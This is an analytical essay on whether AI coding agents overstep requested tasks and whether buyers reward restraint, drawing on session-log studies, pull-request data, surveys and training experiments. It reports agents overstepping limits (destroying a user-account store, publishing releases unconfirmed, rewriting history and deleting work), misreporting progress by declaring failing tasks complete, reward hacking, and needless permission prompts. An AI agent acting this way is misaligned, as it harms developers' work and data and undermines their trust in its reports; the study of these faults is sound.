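Users seem to complain about overreach much more often than about cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, a common term for this kind of cheating. Nobody verified the reports, and unwanted changes are easier to notice than cheating, so these figures can't show which fault is more common.

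Public scores could still change what buyers reward, because they let a company compare models before it signs a contract. InternetUA says one purpose of the tracker is to help businesses judge the risks of deploying a model. No comparable public ranking covers over-editing in current commercial agents, so a buyer might use the cheating score instead and choose badly. Finding out whether the models with the best scores also win more customers would require sales data.

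### Whether restraint costs capability

If training for restraint made agents worse at programming, sellers would have to give up some performance to provide it. Zhu and colleagues tested whether it does by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in four ways to make smaller edits. In supervised training, the model learned to copy ideal repairs. In a variation, it copied the smallest of its own successful repairs. In preference training, it learned to favour its smallest successful repair over its largest. In reinforcement learning, it attempted each repair 16 times and received a score for every attempt.

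A failed repair scored −0.2, and a successful one scored 0.1 minus its excess. A successful repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one. The table shows each version's results on kinds of bug that were not in its training, and the change in its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | New bugs fixed | Excess | Change on LiveCodeBench |
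|---|---|---|---|
| Copying ideal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Copying its own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preferring smaller repairs | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Training a model to copy ideal repairs seriously damaged its general ability, while reinforcement learning left that ability about the same. Reinforcement learning also produced the smallest edits of the three methods that still fixed most bugs. On real bugs in Java programs, a language outside its training, the reinforcement-trained model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while its success rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. A larger model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with success falling from 14.9% to 14.5%.

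Other results suggest that restraint need not reduce performance. Asking for minimal changes raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points on average. In OverEager, the OpenHands harness overreached least and completed the most tasks. The comparison slightly favours OpenHands, because it had twice as long per task as the other harnesses and the researchers excluded its timed-out runs. But timeouts made up under 3% of runs for the two models with published counts, so including them would lower its completion rate by only about two percentage points.

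These tests all use tasks on which restraint could hardly reduce success, provided the agent understood them. Zhu and colleagues studied bugs for which a tiny repair was always correct, and OverEager includes only tasks that an agent can finish without overstepping. The tests show that agents often overstep when doing so doesn't help them finish the task, but they don't cover small requests that expose a design problem only a broad rewrite would fix. The DeepSWE results of Goel and colleagues hint that restraint reduces success on harder work, but the study compared existing models and did not train any to be more restrained.

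Even when restraint has no downside, it earns sellers no credit on ordinary benchmarks, which measure only whether the code passes the tests. A one-line repair and GPT-5.4's 60-line repair both count as one success. An agent that stopped to ask about a file it was unsure about might even score lower, because most benchmarks have nobody to answer.

Training that rewards only test results also fails to discourage unnecessary edits. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded their model only for correct repairs, its average excess was 0.189, nearly four times the figure when they also rewarded small edits. The model with the combined reward also fixed more bugs, 78.2% compared with 73.5%, partly because the smallest repair was always correct in their data. LiveCodeBench doesn't measure the size of edits, so the only benefit it showed from the combined reward was the gain of 0.6 points.

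## What session logs and pull requests show about unasked changes

Session logs record what a developer typed and what the agent did in reply, so they give some evidence of whether people mind overreach. Benchmarks can't show this because they don't involve a developer. Pull requests cover a later stage, when someone decides whether to accept the work. However, session logs and pull requests reveal overreach only when somebody reacts to it.

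### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues combined two collections of logs that developers had chosen to make public. One has 14,789 sessions, mostly with agents inside code editors such as Cursor, and the other has 5,785 sessions with agents that run in a terminal. Together they cover 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026.

GPT-5.4, an AI model, read each full session and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. An episode counted only if the developer then corrected the agent or objected, and the model had to quote the relevant messages. It listed 29,896 candidates, then dropped 46% of them in a second pass because the quotations didn't support the claim, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. On a sample of 30 sessions, reviewers rated how completely the method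 found the valid episodes, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2.

In about 15% of the rejected candidates, or roughly 2,060, GPT-5.4 had criticised the agent for an unrequested action although the developer showed no dissatisfaction. The final set contains about 1,640 episodes that Tang and colleagues label self-initiated overreach. On this rough count, developers let more unrequested actions pass than they complained about. They may have welcomed some of those they let pass and not noticed others, and GPT-5.4 may have misjudged what some requests implied.

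### Seven kinds of complaint

GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into seven forms, using definitions that two researchers developed from samples. On 100 episodes that the researchers also labelled, the model matched their agreed answer 84% of the time. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the percentages below can't be added together.

| Form | Example | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
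| Constraint violation | Asking for confirmation after the developer said not to | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Building endless scrolling when the developer wanted pages | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Declaring ten of ten tasks complete when a feature still failed | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Adding a test that expected the wrong year | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
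| Wrong diagnosis | Blaming old settings for errors in the current code | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Self-initiated overreach | Editing a document when the developer only asked a question | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed command | Using Linux-style commands in a Windows terminal | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

This averages about 30 complaints about broken constraints and 8 about self-initiated overreach per 100 sessions, though some sessions had several complaints.

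Neither figure measures overreach exactly. Many constraint violations have nothing to do with scope, such as ignoring an existing to-do list. Others are clear over-editing, like the one-column database change that grew into a full migration, which counted as a violation because the developer had asked for a minimal change. Overreach in the broad sense therefore accounts for more than 10.20% of complaints, but the labels don't show how much more.

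In 39% of the episodes of self-initiated overreach, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. A seller could reduce that kind of overreach by making its agent better at understanding requests, without training it to be more cautious.

### Why stated rules still get broken

Tang and colleagues found that broken rules made up the largest share of complaints. In OverEager's small paired test, which measured how often agents failed, stating what the user had authorised almost eliminated overreach. These findings are compatible because a share of complaints doesn't measure how often agents fail.

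Suppose, for example, that developers state a limit in 1,000 requests and the agent breaks it 40 times. In another 1,000 requests they state no limit, and the agent oversteps 170 times. Developers who stated a limit know exactly what went wrong and complain about 38 of the 40 cases. The others complain about only 34 of the 170. In this example, stating a limit cuts overreach by about three quarters, but the requests with a stated limit still produce more complaints.

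OverEager's rules limit risky actions, while developers in real sessions also make rules about working style and methods. Agents may follow those style and method rules less reliably.

Real sessions are also longer than OverEager's tasks, which state the limits in the task prompt. The median terminal session has five user messages, and one in twenty has at least 59, so a harness may lose early instructions. But Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of episodes to lost context, and 36.49% to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts on causes only 72% of the time. Still, they suggest that developers can't fully control an agent by writing better rules, so sellers have room to improve how well their agents follow instructions.

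### What the complaints cost

Most complaints involved no lasting damage. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

In one of those 11 episodes, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's change to the cloud settings replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data. The developer then found that the agent's next change would have deleted the store again. Other agents published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 episodes damaged systems outside the project.

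Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,870. A developer who runs five sessions a day would see one roughly every 374 working days, which is too rare to compare agents from experience. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-5.4 was less accurate on severity than on any other label, getting it right 64% of the time. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that the share of hard-to-reverse episodes stayed below 2%.

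Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, have a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. Developers took over most often after self-initiated overreach, in 13.33% of overreach episodes with a visible resolution. If overreach had visible resolutions as often as other problems did, that percentage represents only about 20 cases.

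Tang and colleagues suggest that developers take over because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse. If so, much of this overreach is easy to fix once someone notices it, which limits how much a developer would pay to avoid it.

### Fewer complaints, but a larger share about rules

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Part of this may reflect a shift from editors to terminals, where sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors. The share of complaints about broken constraints rose, while the share about self-initiated overreach fell. In terminal sessions alone, the fall in overreach was small enough to be due to chance.

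A rising share doesn't mean that agents broke more rules. If total complaints fell from 100 to 60 while the share about rules rose from 30% to 45%, the number about rules would still fall from 30 to 27.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code because tests can measure it, while obedience to a developer's rules is harder to score. This fits the economic prediction that sellers improve what buyers can measure. But it doesn't explain why the share of overreach fell, since popular benchmarks don't measure overreach either.

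### What developers keep and throw away

The terminal sessions came from an early release of a collection that has since tripled in size. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects as of September 2026. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that links each session to the code they eventually committed (saved to the project's history), so the collection shows what they discarded as well as what they wrote to the agent.

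Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and agents rewrote most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of the deletions and found that 92 had not reappeared in any form.

These figures don't measure over-editing, because developers also delete buggy code and failed experiments, and some of the lines they keep may be unnecessary. In the April release, only 44.3% of agents' lines reached a commit. The higher figure in the later release may reflect a different group of users and products more than better agents, because the number of projects more than tripled between the releases and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

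Generating code that is later discarded costs little. When the developer and the agent both wrote code, the median computing cost was $0.92 per 100 committed lines, and about 44% of the agent's lines were never committed. If cost rises in proportion to lines written, the discarded lines account for about $0.40 of the $0.92. A developer's time at $100 an hour costs that much in about 15 seconds, so reading the discarded code probably costs far more than generating it.

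Users in the Claude Code sessions objected after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent after another 4.5%. When one user asked for an update to a project's introductory file, the agent began installing software, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Most objections probably weren't about scope, because the count includes any correction or report of a fault. An AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so many objections may have been users routinely guiding the agent.

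People who let the agent write virtually all the code objected about as often as those who wrote some themselves, but they kept more of the agent's lines (65.0% compared with 55.9%). Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have served these users better, or that the users may have checked less. These users could also be objecting to faults in the running program without reading the code. Sessions in which the agent writes virtually all the code grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. If these users do read fewer diffs, demand for small diffs may weaken as their numbers grow.

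### When developers stop the agent

Observing developers reveals reactions that logs don't record. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 open problems in projects they had worked on before. The agent made unrequested changes after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for a code change.

One developer was pleased that the agent "anticipated what I wanted to do". Another had to reject the extra changes and write a new prompt asking for only the original change. A third lost the test log they were reading when the agent ran new tests without being asked. A fourth gave up on a problem after a long series of commands damaged the working environment.

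In a study by Kumar and colleagues, developers stopped the agent after only 11% of prompts and rejected its code changes about 10% of the time. They usually asked for corrections instead. They stopped it more often when it did more, in 39% of responses with more than three actions compared with 9% of shorter ones. The study used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of the developers were new to such agents. The researchers had also told them to use the agent for everything if they could, so developers working freely might have given up on it sooner.

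Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as possible reasons why the agent works independently for longer stretches.

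By mid-2026, according to later figures from Anthropic, 62% of users had switched permission prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These users accepted more risk to avoid interruptions, so an agent that asks permission more often is unlikely to attract them. They might still value one that makes fewer unnecessary edits.

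Users pay more attention to plans. In the SWE-chat data, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended when the agent had finished planning and was about to start work, although that step made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions. Correcting the scope at that point is easy because the agent hasn't changed any code yet. A seller could use this by showing users what an agent intends to change, even if the model is no more likely to stay within the task.

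### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

If reviewers dislike oversized changes, they should reject them more often. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in popular public projects. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them into the main code.

The unmerged ones were slightly larger. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta,

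δ = P(U > M) − P(U < M)

where U is the size of a randomly chosen unmerged pull request and M is the size of a merged one. In absolute terms, delta was 0.17 for changed lines and 0.10 for changed files. Ignoring ties, 0.17 means that the unmerged request was the larger of the two about 58.5% of the time. The difference in failed automated checks was greater, at 0.24.

Ehsani and colleagues also estimated how each factor affected the odds of a merge, controlling for the others. Each failed check lowered the odds by about 15%. They put the effect of one extra line at about 1%, but the coefficient they report implies only about 0.3% for 1,000 extra lines. A few enormous pull requests could have distorted that estimate, so size may still matter among ordinary ones, but a failed check is clearly a better predictor of rejection.

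The reasons for rejection also suggest that overreach is rarely the cause. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available. In 38% of the sample, nobody had meaningfully reviewed the work. Another 23% duplicated other pull requests, and 17% failed automated builds or tests. Only 4% were classed as unwanted features, a category that includes excessive changes. In one of these, a maintainer complained that there was "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pieces. In about 1% of the sample, the agent had failed to follow a reviewer's instructions.

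*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) sorted 326 rejected bug fixes by reason into 12 groups, none of which was for unrelated changes. Someone else had already solved the problem in 22.1% of cases, tests failed in 18.1%, and the fix was wrong or incomplete in 15.3%. This evidence is only partly independent because both studies drew on the same large collection of pull requests. Research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) similarly found that only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

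These studies probably understate the effect of overreach, because they assigned each rejected pull request one main reason. If an agent rewrites ten unrelated files and breaks a test, the rejection counts as a test failure. Size may also explain why nobody reviewed some pull requests, since about half of the reviewers in the survey described earlier were inclined to put off very large, undivided ones.

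Maintainers can also ask for changes instead of rejecting the work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones and found that the Claude Code pull requests added more code. About 55% of the Claude Code pull requests that maintainers merged needed no further changes. Some of the extra code tested the new features, and reviewers may have wanted those tests. People who submit agents' work have often trimmed it already, so much of the original overreach may not appear in the pull request.

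Merge rates are also a poor way to compare products. Maintainers merged 82.6% of the pull requests from Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent. That gap may reflect when each agent opens a pull request and who uses it, as well as the quality of its code.

### Whether agents' code lasts

If agents add code that projects don't need, developers might remove it soon after merging it. Agent code should then have higher churn than human code, meaning that developers soon rewrite or delete a larger share of it. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) measured churn in about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. They checked whether the lines added in each pull request's first commit survived unchanged for three days, one week and three weeks. Human-written lines survived more often than those from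 any of the five agents, but the differences were small.

Many of the agents' pull requests were in projects with few followers, so differences between projects could explain part of the gap. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) also found churn of 7.33% in agents' code, compared with 4.10% in human code. Developers removed names introduced by agents, such as function names, after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those introduced by humans.

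*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reached a different conclusion, finding that projects reversed 6.1% of pull requests from Codex, about half the rate for human ones. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined why such studies disagree. It tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count each line separately and whether to compare code only within the same project.

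The results for Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision, depended on how the researchers compared the code. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in one project often change together. A team that replaces a 5,000-line module makes one decision, and counting it as 5,000 separate events makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. When they compared code within the same project, none of the analyses showed a difference.

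Code from agents that developers supervised more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also repeated five published studies on their own data and found that varying a single design choice changed each result. The higher churn that Popescu and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence that agents write code nobody needs.

Even a perfect measure of churn would be weak evidence of over-editing, because an unnecessary check can stay in a program for years if nobody has a reason to touch it, and developers rewrite useful code whenever a product changes. Earlier research cited by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that later edits to AI-created files most often extended their features, while edits to human-written files most often fixed bugs.

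### Silent fixes, lost users and missing sales data

Counts of complaints miss developers who fix the problem without saying anything. Someone who deleted 60 unwanted lines without comment would not appear among Tang and colleagues' episodes. Developers in SWE-chat deleted almost a third of the agents' lines, and many of those deletions could have been silent fixes.

Some of the worst sessions are missing. If a developer throws away everything an agent wrote, Entire.io may never publish the session. The average success rating in Baumann and colleagues' data is 73.2 out of 100. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9, and if 30% were missing, it would be 51.2. The data also excludes private company projects, although companies are important customers.

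People who stop using an agent also disappear from the logs, so the remaining users may be more tolerant than the original ones. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of another, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Those developers came back despite the trouble, but the logs don't show how many others stopped using the agent.

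None of these collections includes subscription or payment data, so they can't show whether overreach makes customers more likely to cancel. Sellers are better placed to find out because they have both usage and billing records. They could compare renewal rates among customers who do similar work with the same product but have experienced different amounts of overreach.

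## What developers say they want in surveys

Surveys let developers who don't appear in session logs say directly what they want. The large surveys cover trust, accuracy, control and cost, which are related to staying within the requested task but distinct from it.

### Trust that depends on checking

The 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer website for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents at work.

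| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The top answer is the best evidence in these surveys that developers want agents to stay within the requested task, because short diffs are easier to check. When developers compared pairs of repairs for Zhu and colleagues, they nearly always found the one with fewer unneeded edits easier to review. But developers can also verify work by running the program or its tests, and then the length of the diff matters much less.

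Developers also limit the damage AI can do by choosing where to use it. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They might give some of that live-system work to an agent that reliably stayed within its task, which would be worth more to a seller than slightly tidier diffs. However, they may be keeping agents away from live systems because they doubt the agents' accuracy or because their employers forbid it.

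### Why trust did not jump from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% is the sum of the four answers in the table that begin "I trust it". In the previous survey, Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. About 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. A developer who expects mistakes but uses the code after testing it could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

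One can just as easily make trust appear to fall by comparing the 33% of respondents who expressed trust in 2025 with the 22.9% in 2026 who trusted AI for "many tasks", with or without important decisions. Neither comparison is sound. The source of the 31% is also unclear, since Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29%. Someone may have confused it with the share of respondents who used AI agents at work in 2025, which was 31%.

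The respondents may also differ from year to year. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they choose to take part and aren't a random sample, so frequent users of the website are more likely to answer.

### Limits on what agents may do

Stack Overflow also surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026. Its *Agents on a leash* reports that 60% block agents from making unapproved changes to their systems, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a similar worry in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where developers' fears about AI centred on losing control.

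These answers are evidence that developers want controls in the harness. Developers can use permission settings to block unapproved changes by any model, but these settings do little to prevent over-editing.

The 60% figure seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that most Claude Code users had at some point turned off at least some permission prompts. But the survey respondents and Claude Code users are different groups, and some of those users may still block dangerous actions by limiting which folders the agent can access or by using an automatic reviewer. People may also describe their general policy in a survey, then make exceptions when they get tired of the prompts.

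### Complaints about wrong answers

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked 31,476 people which problems they had run into with AI tools. The most common, chosen by 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". In the same survey, 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time, and 16% found it hard to understand how or why the code worked.

Over-editing could contribute to all three complaints. A 60-line fix for a one-line bug gives the developer more code to understand and more places where a new bug could be. But an agent can also write almost-right code without changing anything outside the task, such as a ten-line fix with one wrong comparison. The survey didn't list unrequested changes as an option, so developers who minded them most had to choose another option or write in an answer. Overall, 11.6% of respondents wrote one in.

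State of AI 2026 is a more recent online survey of 7,258 web developers. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were their most common pain point, followed by code quality, according to *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, an episode of Bos and Tolinski's web development podcast (2026). A hallucination is a false statement or invented detail, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Askayo (2026), in *The Hype Meets the Data*, adds that developers particularly resent how confidently models present wrong answers.

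Poor code quality might include unneeded code, but it might also include duplicated, slow or badly organised code. On this evidence, a seller with a fixed research budget would probably please more developers by reducing errors than by shrinking diffs. The ranking may not hold for developers in general, because a survey about AI tends to attract developers who already use and care about it. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes the survey's organisers giving this warning.

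### How experienced developers keep control

Open-ended questions let developers bring up overreach without being asked about it directly. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years' professional experience. Eight of the 13 said agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages.

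One survey respondent complained of "messy and unnecessarily long code" from agents given too few instructions. Another said an agent's narrow focus led to "many more details being changed than required". One of the observed developers was annoyed when an agent edited a file he was working on.

Most of them dealt with this by giving the agent less to do at a time. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across the 13 was 1.8 steps per prompt. One wrote a prompt with a detailed three-step plan for a new feature but told the agent to do only the first step. Two developers refused packages that their agents tried to install.

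A more restrained agent could save some of this effort, but the developers would probably still have broken up the work, because they also wanted to check the design and catch mistakes early. Huang and colleagues don't separate time spent preventing overreach from time spent on ordinary supervision.

How closely developers read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine of the 13, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change. Three working outside their expertise let the agent lead and mostly watched its decisions and the running program. This fits the earlier economic argument that small diffs are worth more to experts, though 13 developers are too few to show how common the pattern is.

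When the survey also asked respondents why they had chosen their tools, 36 of the 99 mentioned how well the tool carried out their requests, 15 mentioned low cost, and 11 mentioned how well it fitted with tools they already used. Carrying out a request well presumably includes not making changes beyond it, but respondents may mainly have meant that the code worked. Another 36 said they had started using some tools out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers. An agent's reputation could therefore attract customers who have never compared its diffs with a rival's.

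The survey respondents are more favourable to agents than developers in general are. Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people contacted responded. The study also dates from August to October 2025, and newer models may need less supervision.

### Other ways to give developers what they want

Vendors could meet most of these wishes without making diffs smaller. Developers who want accuracy may be happy with a better model that still tidies neighbouring code, and those who want control may be content with a plan to approve and a reliable undo button.

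Developers who want easy verification may even prefer larger diffs. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a date calculation. One agent changes a single line, and another makes the same change and adds 40 lines of tests for leap years and time zones. The second diff takes longer to read, but the developer may find it easier to trust. Tests were the largest category of extra edits in the comparison by Goel and colleagues, so much of what counts as over-editing there may be what the 48% want. An unrequested rewrite of working code, however, gives the developer more to verify.

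Survey answers about security are just as ambiguous. In the April survey, 44% of respondents strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% in 2025. Restraint would help if they feared that an agent would copy a password into the wrong file, but not if they worried about sending private code to an AI company at all.

### Developers who want agents to take initiative

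Many developers want agents to do more. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 20 of the 99 respondents preferred to use agents for all or most tasks. One called the newest models "surprisingly good at developing even larger tasks". On average, respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that in State of AI 2026, the average share of code that developers generated with AI rose from 28% to 54% in a year.

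Developers who delegate larger tasks don't necessarily want agents to go beyond what they asked for. A developer who asks for a complete booking website has authorised hundreds of decisions about its pages and database, so an agent that makes them without asking is still within scope. It would be a nuisance if it stopped to confirm every button colour. These developers want an agent that can judge how much freedom a request gives it.

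Some developers also want agents to suggest ideas they hadn't thought of. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 34 survey respondents used agents as brainstorming partners, and one observed developer asked an agent to challenge his proposal. An agent can do both in conversation without changing any files. Staying within the requested task conflicts with what developers want when they would welcome changes they didn't ask for, as one developer did in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

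The same developer can want an agent that makes fewer unrequested changes and asks for permission less often. On the podcast, Tolinski described cancelling a ChatGPT subscription partly because OpenAI's Codex was "writing so much unnecessary code". Tolinski also disliked the quality of its code for web pages. Tolinski had moved most coding work to Claude Code, but complained that it asked permission to read a file it had just been told to read. For jobs such as deleting 100 files from a storage drive, Tolinski preferred a more permissive agent called Pi. A seller that restrained its agent by adding permission prompts might have kept Tolinski's coding work but lost the file management.

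### From a wish to a payment

Survey respondents can ask for accuracy, control, speed and a low price all at once, but when they buy a tool, they have to give something up. Even the developers who most dislike over-editing may not pay more to avoid it.

Many developers don't pay for AI tools themselves. Bos and Tolinski report that 40% of respondents to State of AI 2026 spent nothing of their own on AI each month. Some rely on free plans, while others have employers who pay. Stack Overflow's April survey suggests that the people who control budgets are less worried about price. Overall, 38% of respondents agreed that cost was a barrier to using agents, but 75% of executives and 65% of engineering managers disagreed. Managers could therefore afford to pay for agents that stay within the task, but they are less likely to read the diffs.

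Accounts conflict on how much cost matters. *Stack Overflow 調查* (林, 2026) cites a report by the news site Quartz that cost now limits the use of AI coding tools more than technical ability does. If so, buyers may resist paying more for an agent that stays within the requested task, unless writing less code also lowers their bill.

Questions about favourite products are a little closer to real choices. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar numbers of users in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, but slightly more respondents wanted to keep using Anthropic's models. In State of AI 2026, Claude Code was both the best-loved coding agent and the one that most respondents or their employers paid for. Developers seem to pay for tools they like, but these answers don't show whether restraint is one reason they like them.

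Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports on a survey in which developers chose between unlimited AI access and a 10% raise. The question involves a trade-off, though only a hypothetical one. A similar question could estimate how much money developers would give up for an agent that stays within the requested task.

### A question that would measure the trade-off

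Market researchers often use choice experiments, in which people pick between products that differ in several ways. A choice between coding agents might look like this.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical bug fix | Changes 10 lines, all needed, and lists other possible improvements | Changes the same 10 lines and 60 others to make those improvements |
| Time per task | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
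| Tasks solved correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Price per month | $40 | $25 |

Each respondent would see perhaps ten such pairs, with the speeds, prices and success rates shuffled so that the restrained agent is sometimes faster or cheaper. Keeping the success rates visible matters, because respondents might otherwise assume that the agent with smaller diffs is also more accurate. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature affects the choice. When the success rates are equal, a simple model is

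V = aR − tM − kP

where V is how attractive an agent is, R is 1 for the restrained agent and 0 for the other, M is minutes per task, and P is the monthly price in dollars. The weights a, t and k come from the respondents' choices. The chance that someone picks Agent A is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

and the extra monthly price that would exactly cancel out the appeal of restraint is a/k.

Suppose the researchers found that a = 0.6, t = 0.08 and k = 0.04, which are invented numbers. Restraint would then be worth 0.6/0.04, or $15 a month. If the two agents had the same speed and price, about 65% of people would choose the restrained one. In the pair shown above, Agent A costs $15 more and takes three minutes longer, so only about 44% would choose it. A survey that asked only whether developers preferred small diffs would show the 65% majority, but not that these differences in price and time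 are enough to reverse it.

The average could also hide a disagreement. If half of developers would pay $40 more for Agent A and the other half would pay $10 more for Agent B, the average is $15 in favour of restraint. A seller would then do better to offer a setting for restraint than to give every customer the restrained agent. The researchers should therefore report results separately for novices and experts, and for users and the managers who buy the agents.

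To give participants a financial stake in their answers, the researchers could give each one $50, draw one of their choices at random, and provide a month of the chosen agent. Participants would keep whatever they didn't spend, so choosing Agent A in the pair above would cost them $15. They should also work with both agents for a few days first, because it is hard to judge from a description how annoying 60 extra lines would be.

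## Controlled trials of developer productivity

Controlled trials randomly assign tasks or people to different conditions, so the groups differ only by chance and in whatever is being tested. A trial could therefore measure how much time an agent saves by staying within the requested task, which surveys and session logs can't. The best-known trials of coding AI compare working with it to working without it, so they are only indirect evidence about this kind of restraint. Some smaller experiments provide more direct evidence because they vary how much an assistant does on its own initiative.

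### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

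Some earlier studies measured productivity by lines of code, commits or pull requests, which unneeded code can inflate. METR avoided this problem by having developers describe each task beforehand and measuring only how long it took to finish.

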